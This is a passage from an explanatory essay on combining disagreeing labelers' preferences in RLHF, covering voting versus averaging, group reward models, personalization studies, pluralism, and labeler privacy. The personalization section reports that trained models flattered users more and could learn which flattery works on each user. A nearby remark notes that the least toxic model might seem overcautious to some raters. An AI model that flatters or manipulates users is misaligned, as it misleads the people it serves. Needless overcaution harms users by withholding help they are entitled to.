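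Their procedure could also remove real disagreements. Annotators discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which response was better, and a later filter kept a pair only if its label matched the prediction of a reward model trained on human-verified choices. The team acknowledges that its protocol may not fully capture minority preferences. Benchmarks that mark one response in each pair as correct can't measure whether those preferences were lost.

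### Averaging weights or counting votes

When labelers' values differ but everyone must get the same answer, the developer needs a rule for combining those values. A vote selects the long response, three to two. Averaging the five labelers' weights gives 0.56 for accuracy and 0.44 for brevity. The long response then scores 0.56 × 1 − 0.44 × 1.5 = −0.1, so the short one wins. The results differ because the average also reflects how strongly each labeler prefers a response, and each Ben prefers the short response twice as strongly as each Ana prefers the long one.

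If accuracy and brevity are uncorrelated, the vote and the average select different responses on 13% of pairs. If the more accurate response is usually longer (a correlation of −0.8), they differ on 23%. In the uncorrelated case, the vote selects the response that people like Ana want on every pair, and the one that people like Ben want on 66% of pairs. The average does so on 87% of pairs for people like Ana and 79% for people like Ben. Across all five labelers, the vote does slightly better (86% against 84%), so the reason to average is to give the minority some influence.

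Ben's larger lean doesn't prove that he cares more than Ana does, though. The developer scaled each labeler's weights to add up to 1, and Ben's lean is larger because these two responses differ more in length than in accuracy. If the developer instead averaged the unscaled weights from the logistic model, labelers who choose more consistently would have more influence. The rule therefore has to specify how to scale the weights and whose to include.

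A linear pooled reward model would produce the same 0.56 and 0.44 only if all five labelers judged the same number of pairs with equal consistency. An explicit, recorded rule doesn't depend on who worked the most hours, and it gives critics something specific to challenge. But it needs reliable weights for every labeler and ignores anything the measured cues don't capture.

Labelers also don't get to say whether they accept an averaged result. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes an alternative called Moral Graph Elicitation. A language model interviews people about what matters to them in particular situations, and the procedure reconciles their values into an explicit target that they endorse. This takes more of their time, and their endorsement doesn't show that people who weren't interviewed would endorse the target too.

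### How the rule changes the trained model

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Dalia Ali and colleagues tested how different ways of combining ratings affect a trained model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to use five-point scales to rate responses to prompts about gender. About three people rated each of 1,761 responses, and they disagreed roughly 85% of the time. The researchers then combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven language models on them.

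| Ratings used for training | Change in the trained models' toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging the ratings worked almost as well, even though an average hides who disagreed, just as a vote does. Unlike a vote, an average still reflects the dissenter's rating. For example, ratings of 5, 5 and 2 average to 4, while the majority's rating is 5. Requiring unanimous ratings may have done badly simply because it left only about 260 responses to train on.

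The rule for handling disagreement among raters mattered more than whose ratings the researchers used. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered the toxicity score by 0.035, while keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote lowered it by 0.084.

GPT-4o-mini, a language model that agreed with human experts 85% of the time, scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses. Lower toxicity doesn't mean that the models treated the raters' views fairly, because the raters disagreed partly about what counts as toxic. Men had rated the same responses as less toxic than women had. Someone who considered most of the original responses harmless might find the "best" model in the table overcautious.

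### Reward models for groups

The developer can fit one reward model to people like Ana and another to people like Ben, instead of merging the labelers' weights. This preserves both sets of priorities, but the developer still has to decide how the system should choose a response. MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, trains the system to maximize the score of whichever group is worst off.

This rule depends on where each group's scores start, but preference labels show only how far apart two responses are for a group. If both groups' scores start at zero for the short response, the long one scores −1.0 for the Bens, so the rule selects the short one. If they start at zero for the long response, the short one scores −0.5 for the Anas, so the rule selects the long one. The developer could start each group at its average score for the current model's responses, but that assumes the current model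 treats both groups equally well.

The method also works poorly for small groups. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) tested it on movie reviews, with a majority that preferred positive reviews and a minority that preferred concise ones. The minority had to make up about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's. Below that share, the reward model trained for the minority was too inaccurate to protect the group.

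Their solution is to learn a set of shared features from everyone's labels and fit only a few weights for each group. This design suits Ana and Ben well because the model can learn what accuracy and brevity look like from both groups' labels, and only the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 differ. In the best case, the trained systems' win rates were 20% higher than with MaxMin-RLHF. The analysis assumes that the developer already knows each labeler's group.

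*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* had to infer the groups from its simulated raters' choices. Using a separate reward model for each group, instead of one pooled model, raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 points to 9.6. But the pooled model was less accurate than chance, so much of the 21-point gain would probably disappear in a comparison with a pooled model that had learned something useful.

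A developer can also keep one reward model but require it to predict every demographic group's choices about equally well, which is how *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) defines a fair reward model. For the five labelers, this would mean giving accuracy and brevity equal weight, which matches both kinds of labeler on 83% of pairs. Compared with the average weights, that is about four points higher for the Bens and about four points lower for the Anas. A model that guessed at random would also meet the requirement, matching everyone on 50% of pairs, so the developer should report how often the model matches labelers as well as the gap between groups.

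Demographic groups are a poor substitute for groups with similar judgment policies, because people with the same demographics can still judge responses differently. In the study by Ali and colleagues, agreement on toxicity within each gender, political or ethnic group was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Adapting to the individual user

If Ana can get long answers and Ben short ones, neither has to compromise on length. The best evidence on whether training can make this possible comes from PRISM-X, in which Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years. Each participant talked to four AI models side by side without knowing which was which.

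| Model | Favorite after one response | Average rating compared with the generic model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings, plus a learned code for each person | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Untrained, but given a written description of the person | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Training on everyone's ratings produced about three-quarters of the improvement, and individual data added only 1.46 points. When participants ranked the models after full conversations, the two trained models did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The model that used written descriptions did worse than the one with no personalization, largely because it gave shorter responses.

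The gain may be small because each person had provided little data. A change in participants' preferences probably doesn't explain it. When they saw what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although 47% edited it when given the chance. The average could also hide larger gains for people with unusual preferences.

The trained models flattered users more than the other two models did (by 0.50 on a ten-point scale) and behaved more like a friend (by 0.63). Participants tended to rate conversations with these traits higher, even after the researchers accounted for length. Pooled training therefore doesn't prevent flattery, but training on individual ratings could teach a system which kind of flattery works on a particular user.

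A setting for response length is safer, because Ben can see what it does and change it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* also found that PRISM participants' comments about length predicted how they rated long answers. People seem to prefer this approach too. In PRISM-X, they rated the acceptability of methods based on what users say or rate at 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences from things like chat history or psychological traits.

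Developers can't rely on simulated users to test personalization. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and conversations and asked it to rank the four models. GPT-4o picked the participant's favorite 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69% of the time.

### Presenting several views

Two people can also give different answers that are both defensible, like the two dates for Malaysia's independence. A chatbot can give both 1957 and 1963 and explain in a sentence what happened in each year. Giving both answers works better for disagreements about substance than for disagreements about length, because a response containing both explanations of the sky would be longer than either one. When the disagreement is about length, it makes more sense to give the short response and offer the long one.

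Researchers call this "Overton" pluralism, after the range of opinions a society considers acceptable. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) contrasts it with steerable systems, which can adopt a particular perspective, and distributional ones, whose answers vary as much as the population's values do. A distributional system would give the long explanation of the sky 60% of the time and the short one 40%. If it didn't know who was asking, users would get the response they prefer only 52% of the time, compared with 60% if it always gave the long one. Distributional systems are therefore useful for predicting survey results but not for answering one person's question.

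In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), an early method, smaller language models trained on the writing of different communities comment on a question, and a larger model uses their comments in its answer. One of its tests measures what share of the relevant values an answer reflects. An answer can do well on such a test by mentioning every view, including ones that don't help the reader. Presenting several views is also wrong when labelers disagreed because of a factual error, since a false belief isn't a legitimate perspective, even if two labelers share it.

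### Labels, privacy and pressure to conform

Under the earlier assumptions, distinguishing Ana from Ben takes about 220 comparisons from each of them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues estimate that a label costs $0.10 to $0.70 and takes between ten seconds and five minutes. That comes to $22 to $154 and 37 minutes to 18 hours of work per person. A company can afford this for a few dozen labelers, but few users would label that many comparisons to improve their chatbot. It therefore seems better to fit weights for labelers and to ask users directly.

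Fitted weights can reveal more than a labeler meant to disclose. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links each rating to a pseudonymous code and a detailed profile of the participant, so researchers can study who prefers what. But someone who judges hundreds of responses about immigration or abortion in effect discloses their political views, and a labeler's employer may be able to connect the code to a name. The developer should store names separately, show managers only group results, and fit only the weights it needs for the decision.

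The developer should be especially reluctant to record how labelers use the screen. A study by He and colleagues logged what annotators looked at and for how long, then gave these logs to language models that predicted each person's choices. The logs often made the predictions worse, so collecting them would reduce labelers' privacy, often without improving the predictions.

Pressure to conform can also defeat an averaging rule. If the two Bens start labeling like the Anas to protect their jobs, the average weight on accuracy rises from 0.56 to 0.8, and the minority loses the influence the rule was supposed to give it. The developer should promise in writing not to use the weights in decisions about pay or dismissal, and should instead judge people's work by how well they label pairs with known answers.

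### Who can settle a value disagreement

Labelers are rarely a good sample of users. Fewer than 20 annotators, some of whom also wrote the paper, produced the human labels for Skywork-Reward-V2. The study by Ali and colleagues included too few conservatives and older people. Even a random sample can be too small. For the sky question, the long response wins a vote if more than half of users are like Ana, but it wins under the average weights only if more than two-thirds are. If 24 of 40 randomly chosen users were like Ana, the true share could plausibly be from 45% to 75%, so the sample wouldn't show which response wins under either rule.

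The choice of labelers can also create a majority that doesn't exist in the population. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians on whether to keep ethnic privileges for the Bumiputera, a category that covers Malays and indigenous groups. Nationally, 49% wanted to keep the privileges and 48% preferred equal treatment for all races and religions. But 73% of Malay respondents wanted to keep them, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. A team hired from only one of these groups would probably show a clear majority for one side.

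A perfectly representative team of labelers could tell the developer what users want, but it wouldn't have the authority to decide for them. Users didn't choose the labelers and can't replace them or appeal their decisions, and the labelers follow the developer's instructions. Labelers may agree because they share values, or because of whom the developer hired and what it told them to reward.

Who should settle a disagreement depends on whom the decision affects. Ben should decide how long his own answers are. If an answer could help someone hurt other people, the user's wishes aren't enough. The law sets some limits, and the developer has to choose a standard within them and take responsibility for it. The developer's claim to decide is weakest on contested public questions such as religion or elections, where it can choose a standard but has no mandate to speak for everyone.

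Ali and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that the central problem is to find a fair process for deciding whose values count. For important questions, that process could be a representative panel with a public mandate. The panel's authority would come from its mandate and how its members were chosen, so a panel that split 60 to 40 would have as much authority as a unanimous one. A developer can't convene a panel for each of the thousands of small choices in its guidelines, but it can publish its defaults and let users change the ones that affect only them.

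*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* argues that alignment can't be neatly divided into technical and value questions. The sky example supports this. How the weights are scaled and where each group's scores start can both change which response wins, and an engineer would normally choose these settings without asking anyone. The developer should therefore record the settings, the rule it used, who approved that rule, and the fact that two of the five labelers preferred the other response.
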